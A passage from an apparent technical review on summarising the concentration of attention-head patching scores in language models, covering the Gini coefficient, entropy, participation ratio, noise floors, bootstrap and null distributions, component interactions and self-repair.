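Hoyer sparsity failed only Cloning, a requirement they concede is arguable for some applications. Their table also marks a closely related measure, the ratio √Σs² / Σs (where s is the absolute value of a score), as failing Rising Tide. This appears to be a mistake, because Hoyer sparsity increases with this ratio when the number of components is fixed, so the two measures must get the same result on Rising Tide. In their test example, adding 0.5 to each of the scores 1, 3 and 5 lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.64, as Rising Tide requires.

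The comparison included two Shannon entropies, one computed from squared values and the other from values that did not add up to 1. Both failed all six requirements. The entropy of shares defined above is a different measure, and its normalised form fails only Cloning when reversed so that higher means sparser. Copying the ten heads of case A raises the normalised entropy, before reversal, from 0.73 to 0.79.

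Effective numbers also fail Cloning, because duplicating every score in the list doubles them. A count should double in this case, since a model with two copies of every important head has twice as many important heads, and a developer who wants to change all of them has twice as many to train.

The six requirements do not single out the Gini coefficient among all possible measures. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, also meets them, although Hurley and Rickard did not include it. It is 1.5 for case A and 0.9 for case B, so two measures that both meet every requirement disagree about whether the cases are equally sparse. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) explains how they are related: both start from the differences between pairs of values, relative to the mean, but the Gini coefficient averages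 the differences themselves and the coefficient of variation averages their squares. A few large gaps therefore count for more in the coefficient of variation. The participation ratio is a version of the same quantity:

participation ratio = N / (1 + coefficient of variation²)

### Adding components that score zero

The Babies requirement is a problem when researchers compare models or component types. Adding Z zero-scoring heads to a list of N changes the Gini coefficient from G to (N × G + Z) / (N + Z). With 90 extra heads, cases A and B both have a coefficient of (4.5 + 90) / 100 = 0.945. *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* states that, in general, the coefficient is never lower than the fraction of values that are zero, which is 0.9 here.

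Normalised entropy halves in both cases, because the maximum entropy used to normalise it doubles from ln 10 to ln 100. The effective numbers and the top-1 and top-5 shares do not change. A top-10% share does change, because it covers one head out of ten but ten heads out of a hundred. In case A it rises from 55% to 100%.

Both kinds of measure can be useful. A Gini coefficient of 0.945 correctly reflects that only a small fraction of the hundred heads are important. An effective number of 3.1 gives a better idea of how many heads to train. But a difference in Gini between a small and a large model may come entirely from heads unrelated to the task.

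A count of components above a cut-off can be even less informative. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the top 2% of learned features in each layer as causally active, which gives 328 out of 16,384 in every layer, whatever the scores. The score needed to reach the top 2% fell by a factor of 20 between layer 1 and layer 23, so a fixed score cut-off across layers would miscount the active features.

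Scoring only a small sample of components tends to make the Gini coefficient too low when a few scores are much larger than the rest, a bias that *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (2025) discusses. In Case A, a random sample of five of the ten heads misses the important one half the time, and the coefficient is then 0. When the sample includes it, the coefficient is 0.53. The average is 0.27, well below the true 0.45. Multiplying by N/(N − 1) does not remove the bias, since the corrected average is 0.33 and the corrected true value is 0.50. A sample is still useful for comparing exact and estimated scores on the same heads, but it gives a poor estimate of concentration in the whole model.

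### Squaring the scores first

Some researchers square the scores before turning them into shares. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, did this for their "index of distributed computation", which is the normalised entropy of squared contributions:

pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ²,  index = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

The contributions c were Shapley values. A neuron's Shapley value is the change in performance when it is added to a group of other working neurons, averaged over many possible groups. Some contributions were negative, and squaring prevents them from cancelling the positive ones.

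Absolute values would also prevent this, without changing the relative sizes. In case A, the top head scores 11 times as much as each of the others. After squaring, it scores 121 times as much, so its share rises from 55% to 93% and the normalised entropy falls from 0.73 to 0.18. In case B, the five strong heads are equal, so squaring barely changes their shares, and the entropy only falls from 0.79 to 0.71. Squaring therefore widens the entropy gap between the two cases from 0.06 to 0.53.

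Squaring can also violate the Robin Hood requirement. If three heads score 0.9, 0.1 and 0, moving half of the second head's score to the third gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The scores are now more even, so an index of distribution should rise. With squared scores, it falls from 0.060 to 0.038, because the combined squared score of the last two heads drops from 0.01 to 0.005. With plain shares, it rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

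Dixit and colleagues applied the index to small networks that classify handwritten digits. The index was higher in networks trained without a penalty on large weights than in those trained with one. Among networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 neurons that contributed most reduced accuracy to chance in those trained with the penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without it. The index therefore tracked a difference in how many neurons the networks relied on.

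They also found that the index fell as networks grew, especially with a penalty. This is harder to interpret because the formula divides by ln N. If a network always relied equally on 40 neurons and ignored the rest, the index would fall from 0.94 with 50 neurons to 0.70 with 200. The exponential of the entropy would be 40 in both cases.

Top-k shares can also be computed from squared values. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured "Top-k Energy", the fraction of the summed squares that belongs to the largest k% of values, and found that a model's last hidden state becomes sparser as questions get harder. Hoyer sparsity and an effective rank showed the same trend. They measured activations, not patch scores. For case A, the Top-10% Energy is 93%, while the plain top-10% share is 55%, so readers need to know whether a reported share refers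 to scores or to their squares.

### Positive and negative scores

Some components work against a behaviour and so get negative scores, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. The Gini coefficient is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if no score is negative. Its numerator adds up the absolute differences between scores, but its denominator contains the total score, which shrinks when positive and negative scores cancel, so the coefficient can exceed 1.

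Four heads with scores of 0.8, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5 have a total of only 0.2, and the Gini formula gives 6.0. If the first score drops to 0.5, the total becomes −0.1 and the formula gives −9.75. With absolute values, the original four scores give a coefficient of 0.14, which correctly reflects that the heads are about equally strong.

Real scores can cancel almost as completely. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports the effects of removing eight first-layer heads, one at a time, at one point in a model's training. Some removals lowered the metric and others raised it, for a net drop of only 0.078. The absolute changes added up to 0.462, so the drops came to 0.270 and the rises to 0.192. With these totals, the Gini formula would give more than 2.5 on the signed values, however the effects were divided among the eight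 heads. Removing all eight together lowered the metric by 2.80, about six times the absolute total, so the individual effects are a poor indication of the combined effect.

The usual solution is to take absolute values. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) used them to compute Gini coefficients for maps of which pixels mattered to an image classifier. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) used them to compare the patch scores of attention heads across languages, because the aim was to locate the important heads regardless of the direction of their effects.

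For fine-tuning, however, the sign of a head's score matters, because training a head that supports a behaviour is a different intervention from training one that suppresses it. Absolute values remove this distinction, while separate tallies of positive and negative scores keep it. For the four heads above, the positive total would be 1.2 from two heads and the negative total 1.0 from the other two, with concentration measured separately for each group.

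*Causal Head Gating* (2025) gives each head separate scores for facilitating a task, interfering with it and being irrelevant to it. On syntax tasks, 63.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and 25.6% did so for facilitation. In mathematics, up to 38.3% of heads consistently facilitated the task and 1.3% consistently interfered. A Gini coefficient computed on absolute values would not distinguish facilitating heads from interfering ones.

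### Gini coefficients for subspaces of GPT-2

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, applied the Gini coefficient directly to patching effects. Their method divides the residual stream of GPT-2 small into subspaces, or groups of directions, and tries to make them as independent as possible. If it works, each piece of information, such as the position of a name, should sit mainly in one subspace, so patching that subspace should have a large effect and patching the others should have little.

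They ran five tests, four on IOI and one on a task where the model must name a year later than a given one. In each test, they patched one subspace at a time from a corrupted run into a clean run, averaged the effect over 1,000 examples, and computed the Gini coefficient across the subspaces. Their formula uses signed effects, but all the effects they printed are positive, so none of those cancelled out.

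To decide what counts as a high value, they looked at examples and arrived at a rule of thumb:

- Above 0.6, they considered the concentration good, with one effect much greater than all the others.
- Around 0.5, they saw some concentration, but spread over "quite a few subspaces".
- Below 0.3, they saw no significant concentration.

Their raw data make it possible to compute the other measures. In the year task, the largest effect among the 13 subspaces was 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest was 5.4. The Gini coefficient is 0.72, the top share is 66% and the participation ratio is 2.2. In an IOI test that divided the stream more simply, into 11 subspaces, the Gini coefficient is 0.46, the top share is 28% and the participation ratio is 6.0. For these two lists, the rule of thumb agrees with the other measures.

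The rule does not hold for every list. Case A has a Gini coefficient of only 0.45, although one head holds more than half the score. If five of 13 subspaces had equal effects and the rest had none, the coefficient would be 0.62, above the threshold, even though none of the five stands out from the others. The meaning of the threshold also depends on the number of components. In GPT-2 small, 57 equally important heads out of 144 would give 0.60 if the rest had no effect. Huang and Hahn calibrated their rule on lists of 11 to 13 subspaces, and it should not be applied to hundreds of heads or thousands of neurons.

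The subspaces also differed in size, from 32 to 192 dimensions in the paper's lists. One huge subspace and many tiny ones could give a high Gini coefficient just because the huge one contains most of the information of every kind. Huang and Hahn therefore also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the number of dimensions in its subspace. A method could still score high on this version by putting most of the variation in the activations into a few directions, so they computed a third version that divides each effect by the variance of its subspace.

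These corrections can change the result substantially. In one IOI test, cutting the residual stream into blocks of its original coordinates gave a Gini coefficient of 0.33. Dividing each block's effect by its number of dimensions reduced the coefficient to 0.05, because nearly all the apparent concentration came from larger blocks having larger effects. Averaged over the five tests and three versions, the paper's method scored 0.71, the best alternative 0.56 and a random division 0.21, although the method's results on individual tests ranged from 0.38 to 0.90.

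Dividing each score by the component's number of weights is unnecessary for a list of heads from one model, since these are normally all the same size. It is useful when a list mixes heads with MLP blocks, which have many more weights. It also gives the score per trained weight, which is a more relevant figure for fine-tuning.

### What to report together

The sorted list of scores, or a plot of its Lorenz curve, contains everything that the summary measures use, and it reveals cases such as A and B at a glance. Where a paper has room only for a few numbers, a good set is:

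- the number of components and the Gini coefficient of the absolute scores, since the coefficient is hard to interpret without the number;
- the participation ratio and the exponential of the entropy, because a large gap between them reveals a long tail of small scores;
- the shares of the top one, five and ten components, and the number that hold 80% of the summed score;
- the positive and negative totals, before taking absolute values.

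Recomputing the measures without the largest component can also show where the inequality comes from. In case A, the other nine heads are equal, so the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0. In case B, removing one of the five strong heads raises the coefficient slightly, to 0.49. The inequality in case A therefore comes from a single head, while in case B it comes from the difference between two groups.

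A single component can dominate to this extent. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) removed the heads of Gemma-7B one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing one head in the first layer raised the loss by 79.78, while removing the next most important head raised it by 1.68. The paper excludes the first-layer head from its ranking of removable heads and recommends reporting medians as well as means. The model depends on this head for predicting text in general, so a high concentration here would not identify a good place to change one particular behaviour.

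*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns of the same problem in patching experiments on how models explain their answers. A metric that responds to generally important components will produce a short list of high scores, which looks like localisation, whether or not those components carry the information under study. In these experiments, the 24 highest-scoring components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random ones, but in a stricter check on an independent subset the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that the researchers had set in advance.

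## Telling concentration from noise and averaging

Patch scores that are pure noise still have a Gini coefficient of about 0.41. A coefficient of 0.45 could therefore come from a model in which no head matters or from one in which a single head produces the whole effect, as an example below shows. To interpret the coefficient, a researcher needs to know what value the same scoring method would give if there were no localised mechanism.

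Noise here means the error in a component's average score from using a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched connections in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. A connection's score often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean, and with attribution patching the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The standard error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. For example, if a head's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.02.

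### The Gini coefficient of pure noise

Suppose that no head has any effect, so the average scores scatter around zero in a normal distribution with standard error σ. Taking absolute values makes all the scores positive, but some are still much larger than others. For a long list, the Gini coefficient is the average gap between two randomly chosen heads divided by twice the average score. With X and Y as the signed scores of two heads, the calculation is:

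1. The average of |X| is m = σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ.
2. For any two numbers, the larger of |X − Y| and |X + Y| equals |X| + |Y|, and the smaller equals the gap between |X| and |Y|. The gap is therefore |X − Y| + |X + Y| − |X| − |Y|.
3. X − Y and X + Y both follow normal distributions with standard deviation √2σ, so their absolute values average √2m each.
4. The average gap is 2√2m − 2m. Dividing by 2m gives √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

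If no head matters, the coefficient stays near 0.41 however many prompts the researcher uses, because σ cancels out.

Noise alone also produces predictable values for the other measures. For 144 heads whose scores are pure noise, the participation ratio is about 92 and the exponential of the entropy is about 108. The top five heads hold about 11% of the total, and it takes half the heads to reach 80%.

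A fixed threshold does not work across settings, because the coefficient that pure noise produces depends on how the researcher prepares the scores. Squaring Gaussian noise before computing the coefficient raises it from 0.41 to 2/π, or 0.64, which would pass the 0.6 threshold that Huang and Hahn set for unsquared effects. Noise with more extreme values than Gaussian noise also gives a higher coefficient, such as 0.50 for Laplace noise. In short lists, the coefficient varies a lot by chance. For thirteen components with Gaussian noise, it averages about 0.39, but values from roughly 0.25 to 0.5 are common.

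Scores with a coefficient below 0.41 can still reflect real effects, because real effects of similar size can easily be more equal than noise. Huang and Hahn's blocks of original coordinates had a coefficient of 0.33, but their effects were all positive and grew with the size of the block, which noise would not produce.

### One head among a thousand

Noise can also hide extreme concentration. Suppose one head has a true effect of 1.0 and 999 others have none, but every average score has a standard error of 0.02. The first head's effect is 50 standard errors above zero, so it would be easy to see in a plot.

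The absolute scores of the other heads average 0.016, which adds up to 15.9. The important head therefore accounts for 1/16.9, or 5.9%, of the total. The Gini coefficient is 0.45, compared with 0.999 without noise. The participation ratio is about 205 and the exponential of the entropy is about 640, but both would be 1 without noise. About 490 heads are needed to reach 80% of the total.

Noise instead raises the coefficient when the true scores are equal. If every head has a true effect of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.003, the coefficient is 0.17 rather than 0. Noise therefore moves both high and low coefficients towards 0.41, so two tasks with very different mechanisms can end up with similar values.

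### Remedies and their biases

The table applies several remedies to the one-head example and to a list of 1,000 heads with no real effects.

| Treatment | Top head's share | Gini, one real head | Gini, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 100 times as many prompts | 39% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Shrink weak scores | 16% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Set scores below 2 standard errors to 0 | 32% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
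| Square the scores | 71% | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Using more prompts is the safest remedy because it makes no assumptions about how many heads matter, but it is slow. A hundred times as many prompts reduce the standard error to 0.002, but the noise still adds up to 1.6. Even with 10,000 times as many, which would be a million prompts if the original experiment used 100, the coefficient is only 0.92.

Shrinkage moves uncertain estimates towards zero. Méloux and colleagues suggest using it to make average scores more stable, though they did not test it. Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the shares, so the version in the table multiplies each score by 1 − (standard error / score)², or by zero if that factor is negative. This barely changes the strong head's score, but it makes pure noise look concentrated.

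Thresholding at two standard errors removes most of the noise but keeps about 45 of the 999 irrelevant heads. Since the other heads score exactly zero, the coefficient is 0.96 even when no head has a real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar error in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because standard analyses did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, they found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

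A cut-off at four standard errors would remove nearly all the noise and leave only the important head. But if another 100 heads had real effects of 0.02 each, for a total of 2.0, the same cut-off would remove nearly all of them too. The researcher would then report that one head accounts for the whole effect when it accounts for a third. Hurley and Rickard object to counting scores above a cut-off because the result depends so heavily on the cut-off chosen.

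Squaring the scores raises the important head's share to 71%, but it exaggerates differences between real effects, as it did for case A. A squared measure also needs its own noise value for comparison.

**Subtracting a noise floor.** If all N scores have about the same standard error σ, noise alone should add about 0.80Nσ to the sum of absolute scores and Nσ² to the sum of squares. Subtracting both gives a corrected participation ratio:

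(Σ|s| − 0.80Nσ)² / (Σs² − Nσ²)

In the one-head example, this reduces the ratio from 205 to about 1. The corrected sum of absolute scores is about 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4, so the other heads could still have real effects that add up to several tenths.

The correction fails when many heads have weak real effects. Noise raises the average absolute score of a head with no effect by 0.80 standard errors, but barely raises the score of a head whose true effect is two standard errors. If 1,000 heads each have a true effect of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.02, the uncorrected ratio is 814 and the corrected one is 372. The true value is 1,000, so the correction makes the effects look much more concentrated than they are.

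### What averaging over prompts hides

Suppose a behaviour has ten types of prompt, and each type uses a different one of ten heads. On any one prompt, a single head has the whole effect, and the Gini coefficient is 0.9. If the scores are averaged over all ten types, they are equal and the coefficient is 0. Both values are correct. Each prompt depends on one head, but a developer who wants to change the behaviour on every type of prompt has to train all ten.

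The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 91 of 100 prompts belong to one type and each of the other nine types has one prompt, the coefficient of the average scores is 0.81.

In a real model, averaging may barely change the Gini coefficient. With 144 heads, of which 134 do nothing, the coefficient is 0.993 for a single prompt and 0.931 for the average, while the participation ratio rises from 1 to 10.

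Language models use different connections for different prompt templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, estimated a score for every connection in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts that test subject-verb agreement, then selected the most important connections for each prompt. The prompts formed two groups by template, and the selected connections overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over both groups would therefore look more spread out than the scores for either. The problem may be smaller for whole heads, such as the Name Mover that Franco and colleagues found in both groups of IOI circuits.

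There are three ways to combine scores from several prompts, and they answer different questions:

- **Average the signed scores, then take absolute values.** This finds heads with a consistent effect across the prompts. Noise shrinks as the number of prompts grows. A head that adds 0.5 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the other half scores zero.
- **Take absolute values, then average.** This finds heads that matter in either direction, including the one in the previous example. But noise no longer cancels. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per prompt, a head with no effect averages 0.16 however many prompts there are. In the one-head example, the important head's share would be 0.6% and would stay there.
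- **Compute the concentration for each prompt, then average the results.** This shows how concentrated the behaviour is on a typical prompt. It is the only one of the three that gives 0.9 for the ten heads above. Scores from single prompts are very noisy, however, so it is better to average the signed scores within each template first and compute one coefficient per template.

For fine-tuning, the signed average is usually the best starting point, because a developer wants heads that affect the behaviour consistently. The per-template results then show whether one small set of heads covers all the prompts.

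Researchers should average patching effects across prompts before dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If they divide first, a tiny change on a prompt with a gap of nearly zero produces a huge score that can dominate the average. Wu and colleagues found this problem with a measure that divides a circuit's error by the gap. For one template, the measure was low on most prompts but reached 20 on one prompt.

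### Weak behaviours look more spread out

The strength of a behaviour also affects concentration. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues multiplied every connection's share of the total by its rank, with 1 for the largest, and added up the results. They call this sum μ, and it is the Gini coefficient in another form:

G = 1 − (2μ − 1) / N

They found that μ was higher, and the Gini coefficient therefore lower, on prompts where switching from the corrupted to the clean input changed the output less. The pattern held well across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Their explanation is that the important connections contribute much more when the behaviour gets stronger, while the others barely change. A constant approximation error could produce a similar pattern, since it would make up a larger share of the total when the real effects are small.

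A task that the model performs confidently tends to have a higher coefficient than one it performs weakly, even if both use the same number of connections. A fair comparison of two tasks should use prompts with similar gaps.

### Split-half reliability

A quick way to check whether the scores contain more than noise is to split the prompts randomly in half, average each component's scores within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the scores from all the prompts is about 2r / (1 + r).

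The comparison should use the scores, not the Gini coefficients, because two halves of pure noise both have a coefficient of about 0.41 and so agree despite containing no signal.

A few large scores can make the usual Pearson correlation high. In the one-head example it is about 0.56, which gives a reliability of 0.71, although 999 of the 1,000 scores are noise. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is about zero. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a milder contrast between the two correlations when comparing attribution patching with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B. Across heads, the Pearson correlation was 0.983 and the Spearman correlation was 0.60, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads. Attribution patching was accurate enough to find the strongest heads, but it ranked the heads as a whole much less reliably.

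The highest scores in a noisy list are partly high by luck, so the top five heads look more important than they are. A researcher can also use the two halves to correct for this selection effect, by choosing the top five from one half and measuring their scores in the other, where the luck does not carry over.

Multiplying a head's scores from the two halves estimates its squared effect without a noise floor, because independent errors cancel on average. In the one-head example, these products add up to about 1.0 with an error of roughly 0.03 from the other heads, so the important head correctly gets nearly all the squared total. Some products will be negative, which rules out computing a Gini coefficient from them.

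### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different sample of prompts. The researcher draws a new set of the same size from the existing prompts, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average scores and their concentration. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. If the prompts come from several templates, the researcher should resample the templates, then the prompts within each one. Otherwise the interval leaves out the differences between templates.

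A bootstrap interval does not correct for noise, and it can be narrow and still miss the true value. Each bootstrap resample adds noise to the noise already in the scores, so the standard error in the one-head example rises from 0.020 to 0.028. The bootstrapped Gini coefficients cluster around 0.44, far from the true 0.999. The participation ratio moves from 205 to about 308, even further from the true value of 1. A large difference between the original value and the bootstrap average is a warning that noise dominates the measure.

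The bootstrap is more informative about which components score highest. Méloux and colleagues used 100 resamples to test how stable the resulting circuits were. On average across their models and tasks, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. They tentatively propose 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to meet a stricter standard by guaranteeing that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

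### Building a null distribution

The 0.41 result assumes normal noise of equal size in every head, which is unlikely to hold exactly. A null distribution made from the model's own scores avoids this assumption. Different null distributions of this kind test different explanations for the observed concentration.

To shuffle the answers, the researcher randomly decides for each pair of prompts whether to swap which name counts as right. A swap only reverses the sign of the change in logit difference, so this requires no new model runs. Within a pair, the researcher must apply the same sign to every head to preserve any correlation between heads. The researcher then averages the scores and computes the concentration as before. Shuffling removes consistent effects but keeps the noise. It has to be done on the raw changes, because a swap reverses the sign of both the numerator and denominator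 of the patch score, leaving the score unchanged.

**Mismatched pairs.** The researcher patches between two prompts that have the same answer but differ in irrelevant words, such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" and "Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". High scores in the same few heads would suggest that these heads respond to any change in the text. The researcher again needs to use raw changes, because normalising would divide by the gap between the two runs, which is close to zero.

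**Randomised weights.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, or with only some blocks randomised. It warns that some effects look large compared with chance but not compared with such a network. For patch scores, this comparison would reveal concentration that comes from the architecture alone.

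With B null lists, the p-value is (1 + the number of null lists at least as concentrated as the real list) / (B + 1). Twenty lists are enough to reach a p-value just under 0.05, though more lists give a better estimate of the typical null value.

In the one-head example, the observed coefficient of 0.45 is about four standard deviations above the null average of 0.41, because the coefficient varies little between noise-only lists of 1,000 heads. The test therefore detects a difference that a threshold of 0.6 would miss. The largest score is a much more sensitive test, since it is 1.0 here and the largest of 1,000 noise scores would typically be about 0.07.

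A low p-value only rules out the particular null hypothesis tested. Scores can be significantly more concentrated than noise and still be spread over hundreds of heads.

### Unrelated tasks

Comparing the scores with those from unrelated tasks tests whether the concentration is specific to the behaviour. The researcher scores the same components on several other tasks, with similar gaps and numbers of prompts, and compares the coefficients and the top components. If every task gives a coefficient of 0.8 and the same top heads, the value reflects the model more than the behaviour.

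Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a related check on Qwen3-4B, where they had located the preference for short-term or long-term options mainly in layers 17 to 35. They could also read out an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from layers 19 to 31 with about 95% accuracy. This does not prove that the model uses the information there, but it shows that these layers are not reserved for temporal preference.

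Wu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on models trained to have few nonzero weights. In sparser models, the circuits for different templates of one task overlapped more. The overlap between circuits for different tasks also increased, to a level comparable with that between templates of one of the tasks. The higher overlap between templates could therefore mean that a sparser model reuses the same parts for every task, rather than that it has merged the templates' circuits into one mechanism.

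### Short lists and models of different sizes

Standard small-sample corrections do not remove the noise in patch scores. Multiplying the Gini coefficient by N/(N − 1) adjusts for having few components, not few prompts. For entropy, the Miller–Madow correction adds (number of categories − 1) / (2 × number of observations). It applies to shares computed from counts, such as word frequencies in a text. Patch scores are not counts, so there is no number of observations to put into the formula. The correction also raises entropy, because estimates from small samples of counts tend to be too low, but noise in the one-head example already makes entropy far too high.

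Noise is especially misleading when models have different numbers of components. Suppose a model with 144 heads and one with 1,024 both use five heads with true effects of 0.2 each, and every score has a standard error of 0.005:

| | 144 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini without noise | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| Gini with noise | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Participation ratio without noise | 5 | 5 |
| Participation ratio with noise | 12 | 114 |
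| Participation ratio after subtracting the noise floor | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Without noise, the larger model has the higher Gini coefficient because it has more heads that do nothing. With noise, its coefficient is the lower of the two, because the small errors in those heads' scores add up. A researcher could conclude that mechanisms become more distributed as models grow, even though both models use five heads. Using the same number of prompts for both models does not prevent this mistake, since the standard errors in the example are already equal.

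The noise-corrected participation ratio is nearly right here because some heads have strong effects and the rest have none. To check whether the correction also works in a real model, the researcher can repeat the calculation with half the prompts. If the corrected ratio changes substantially, the scores are still too noisy to compare the models.

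## Testing the top components together

A patch score comes from changing one component while all the others work normally. Every concentration measure adds up these scores, which assumes that the components contribute independently. If they don't, the scores can make a spread-out mechanism look concentrated or a small one look diffuse. The remedy is to change the top components together, since using more prompts won't correct the error.

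### AND, OR and chains

Suppose five heads produce an entire behaviour. In the table, "removing" a head means corrupting its activation in the clean run.

| How the heads combine | Score for removing one | Score for restoring one | Heads to remove for 80% loss | Heads to restore for 80% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds a fifth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| AND: a later component needs all five signals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
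| OR: any one signal is enough | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Chain: each head passes its result to the next | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reversing the direction of patching swaps the results for AND and OR gates, as in the earlier case of heads A, B and C. The totals are also misleading, because the five removal scores add up to five times the whole effect with an AND gate and to 0 with an OR gate. With a chain, the total is five times the whole effect in both directions.

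Real behaviours can combine these arrangements, which distorts the shares. Suppose two heads in an OR arrangement produce 80% of a behaviour and a third head independently produces the other 20%. Removing heads one at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.2. The third head has the entire score, and the Gini coefficient takes its maximum value, even though the other two heads produce most of the behaviour. AND arrangements have the opposite effect. If five heads in an AND arrangement produce half of a behaviour and a sixth head independently produces the other half, all six score 0.5, so the sixth has only 17% of the total score despite producing half of the behaviour.

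A researcher can measure how far two components depart from independence:

interaction = score for changing both − sum of their separate scores

When components are removed, the interaction is positive for an OR gate and negative for an AND gate. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction in GPT-2 small on two datasets that test for gender bias. It ranged from about −0.0004 to +0.005 for pairs of heads in three layers, and from about −37 to +11 for pairs of MLP blocks. The ranges come from different datasets and are not comparable, but both include positive and negative values. Adding single scores can therefore overestimate the joint effect of some pairs and underestimate that of others in the same model.

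An informal forum post from 2026 describes a much larger interaction. The prompt gave Qwen1.5-1.8B a list of four fruits, repeated three of them, and left the model to name the missing one. Restoring either head 4 or head 9 of layer 12 alone closed 17.2% of the gap between the runs, while restoring both closed 74.8%. Restoring all 16 heads in the layer closed 79.9%. Together, the two heads recover more than twice the sum of their separate scores, as in a partial AND gate.

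This result needs replication because it comes from a single pair of prompts, and because the post also gives exactly 17.2% for the layer's MLP block, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Ablating all 16 heads left 92.6% of the logit difference on the clean prompt but removed nearly all of it on the corrupted one. The author concludes that corruption takes away the model's alternatives. But the corrupted prompt is also a valid example of the task, with its own right answer, so the layer may instead be necessary only for some lists.

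### Self-repair

Later components can also change their behaviour when an earlier one is missing, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of each attention layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and recompute the later layers.

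In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of useful input. Ablating layer 18 on one prompt, for example, made the attention in layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

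This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair. It may still contribute in GPT-2, as Wang and colleagues suggested.

Self-repair can make contributions look more equal than they are. If two heads have direct effects of 1.0 and 0.2, the first has 83% of the total. If later components make up for 70% of the first head's loss and none of the second's, the scores become 0.3 and 0.2, and the first head's share falls to 60%.

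Multiplying the scores by a fixed factor would not undo this. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later-layer heads. The size of the self-repair differed between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the right answer's logit rose after the ablation.

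They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Here r is the old divisor over the new one. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half of the head's contribution. The same formula applies to the logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit and therefore less affected by this kind of repair. With GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI, the change would be −0.44.

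Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. The second layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the first layer's output. A layer's direct effect can therefore overstate how much of its output survives to the end of the model. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so results on how GPT-2's layers interact may not carry over to newer models.

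To check for self-repair, a researcher can run each ablation twice, once normally and once with all later components and the normalisation factor fixed at their clean values. If the loss is much larger in the second run, later components were compensating in the first.

### When every single score is zero

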